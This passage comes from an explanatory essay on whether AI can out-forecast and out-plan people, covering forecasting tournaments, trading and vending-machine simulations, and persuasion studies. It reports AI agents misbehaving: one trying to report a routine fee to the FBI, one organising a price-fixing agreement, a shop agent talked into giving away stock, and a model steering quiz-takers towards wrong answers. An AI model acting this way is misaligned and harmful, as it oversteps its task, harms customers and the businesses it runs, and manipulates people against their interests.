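| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

In the summer, two equally good teams would have produced a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The change between the last two seasons was also too small to be significant, so we can't tell from the table whether the bots are still gaining. Some individual Pros still beat every bot, nine of the ten in spring and four in summer. Adding more bots to a combined forecast doesn't automatically improve it. The combined forecast of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

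On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, Metaculus's own forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting firm.

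ForecastBench, another ongoing test, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

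Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked mostly alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Its stronger objection is that some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the bots can see the market price. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analyzed the August results and found that none of the 527 forecasters beat the price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so on these questions parity may mean that both sides are about as good as the market.

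Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on it. Before the September 2025 meeting, where the Fed did cut rates, superforecasters held the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. One such success could be luck, but Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

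All this evidence covers short periods. The Cup's forecasts extend four months ahead, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. Researchers can test longer horizons by asking a bot about past events and giving it only information from before they happened, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, casts doubt on claims of parity from such tests because later information often leaks in.

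### Agents that run a business

A business acts on its forecasts, and other people respond to what it does. Betting on forecasts is a simple case. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat it, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

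General models did worse at trading in larger markets. In late 2025, an experiment called Alpha Arena gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for about two weeks. Two made money, and the other four lost between 31% and 63%. Two weeks is far too short to rank them, but a group with a reliable edge would be unlikely to lose so much.

In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one human who tried it finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with less than $500. In another run, it declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee kept leaving the account, tried to report this to the FBI as a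 crime.

A harder version simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 on average, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. When several agents competed, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement. Newer models may well earn more.

Real customers were harder to handle than simulated ones. In spring 2025 Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. Later versions, with better models and tools, mostly made money, until journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded one to give away its stock, including a games console. The journalists found a specific weakness by looking for one, as amateurs did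 when they learned to beat superhuman Go programs. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, expects rare but persistent errors of this kind to keep AI out of work that demands high reliability until at least 2029.

### Writing the problem down for a solver

A language model can help apply solvers in the open world by writing the formal problem. Suppose the coffee shop delivers to 30 cafés. The owner writes a page about vans, opening hours and a driver who has to be home by four. The model turns the page into variables and rules, and a program like CP-SAT looks for the best schedule. But the solver's guarantee covers only the rules it receives. If the model omits the driver's deadline, the solver may schedule him until seven. Leaving out a rule can never make the best schedule look worse, so an unusually good result may mean that a rule is missing.

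In 2024 Chenyu Huang and colleagues measured how often this translation works, counting an answer as right if the solver's optimum matched the known one. On short textbook-style problems, GPT-4 got 47% right, and a much smaller model that they had trained for the task got 86%. On 100 problems from industry, GPT-4 got 28% and the smaller model got 38%. A year later Ziyang Xiao and colleagues checked several such tests and found errors in at least 54% of those industrial problems, which partly explains the low scores. The models are also two years old, and current ones probably do better.

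An owner can catch some mistakes by reading the schedule, because it's easier to notice that a driver gets home at seven than to list every rule in advance. A misunderstood goal is harder to notice, because the schedule may still look sensible.

### Changing the problem

The other approach is to change the setup so that the hard problem doesn't have to be solved. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of self-driving cars. A car may be worse than a person at judging a scene by sight, but engineers can add a laser sensor that measures distances directly.

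The coffee shop can do something similar about its rival. If both shops charge $12, each makes $320 a day. If the first shop publicly promises to match any lower price, its rival can no longer take customers from it by cutting to $10. Each shop would sell 50 bags and make $300, so the cut would cost the rival $20 a day. In this example no price is better for the rival than $12, and the first shop doesn't have to predict a price war.

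The promise works only if the rival believes it, and it doesn't stop the rival from opening a café. It is also worse for customers, who go on paying $12. The price-fixing agent in Andon Labs' simulation went further. Redesigning the environment can therefore give a planner an advantage that skill at prediction wouldn't, but this usually requires other people's cooperation or power over them, and some of the methods are illegal.

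### How much of an edge to expect

Nobody seriously claims that a machine could plan perfectly in the open world. Whether one could plan better than people depends on how far people are from the best planning possible. In chess, that gap turned out to be large. On the first version of Vending-Bench, an unreliable model with plenty of room for improvement earned more than twice as much as the one person tested, although a single person is a weak baseline.

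*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that an AI's advantage over people shrinks as plans get longer, because chance events accumulate and extra thinking helps less and less. Barak and Edelman conclude that people who set long-term strategy and use AI for shorter tasks could compete with an AI that plans everything itself. They consider these claims likely to be true, but not proven.

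The argument is right about single predictions. If a question is so remote that the best available estimate is 50%, everyone who knows this forecasts it equally well. But a planner can revise its plan as events unfold, and small advantages add up over many decisions. Skilled forecasters can also see further ahead. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen about as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The 2026 results don't settle the matter. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI firm Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

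In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more specific prediction, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. They expect that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because much of the error is unavoidable and people are already close to the lowest error possible. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. On a podcast from the digital-rights group EFF, Narayanan said that no "magic piece of text" could convince people of something they never wanted to believe.

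*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, describes both predictions as already false or soon to be. That was premature for forecasting. The bots have caught up with the Pros without clearly passing them, which is what we would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but also if the bots are about to pass the Pros. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten, which generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their prediction a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years. If the bots' score stays near zero through several more seasons, that will be good evidence that people are close to the limit for questions of this kind.

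The evidence on persuasion looks worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones. When the aim was to mislead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and paid human persuaders by about eight. The quiz-takers lost money when they were misled, so in a small way they acted against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and that people care less about a quiz answer than about their deeper beliefs.

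Machines could also out-plan people without forecasting any better. According to Hindustan Times, a superforecasters' prediction can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. De Neufville points out that decision-makers need to compare many possible actions, and human forecasters are usually too slow and expensive to assess each one. A company that can afford forecasts for a thousand plans will often find a better plan than a rival that can afford three, even if each forecast is equally accurate.

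Choosing a plan is only part of the work. Narayanan argues in a set of slides that AI can no longer improve mainly by learning from the internet and has to learn by doing, so how fast people adopt it limits how fast it improves. A thousand forecasts can help the coffee shop narrow down which prices to try, but learning how its customers and its rival respond to a new price still takes weeks or months.
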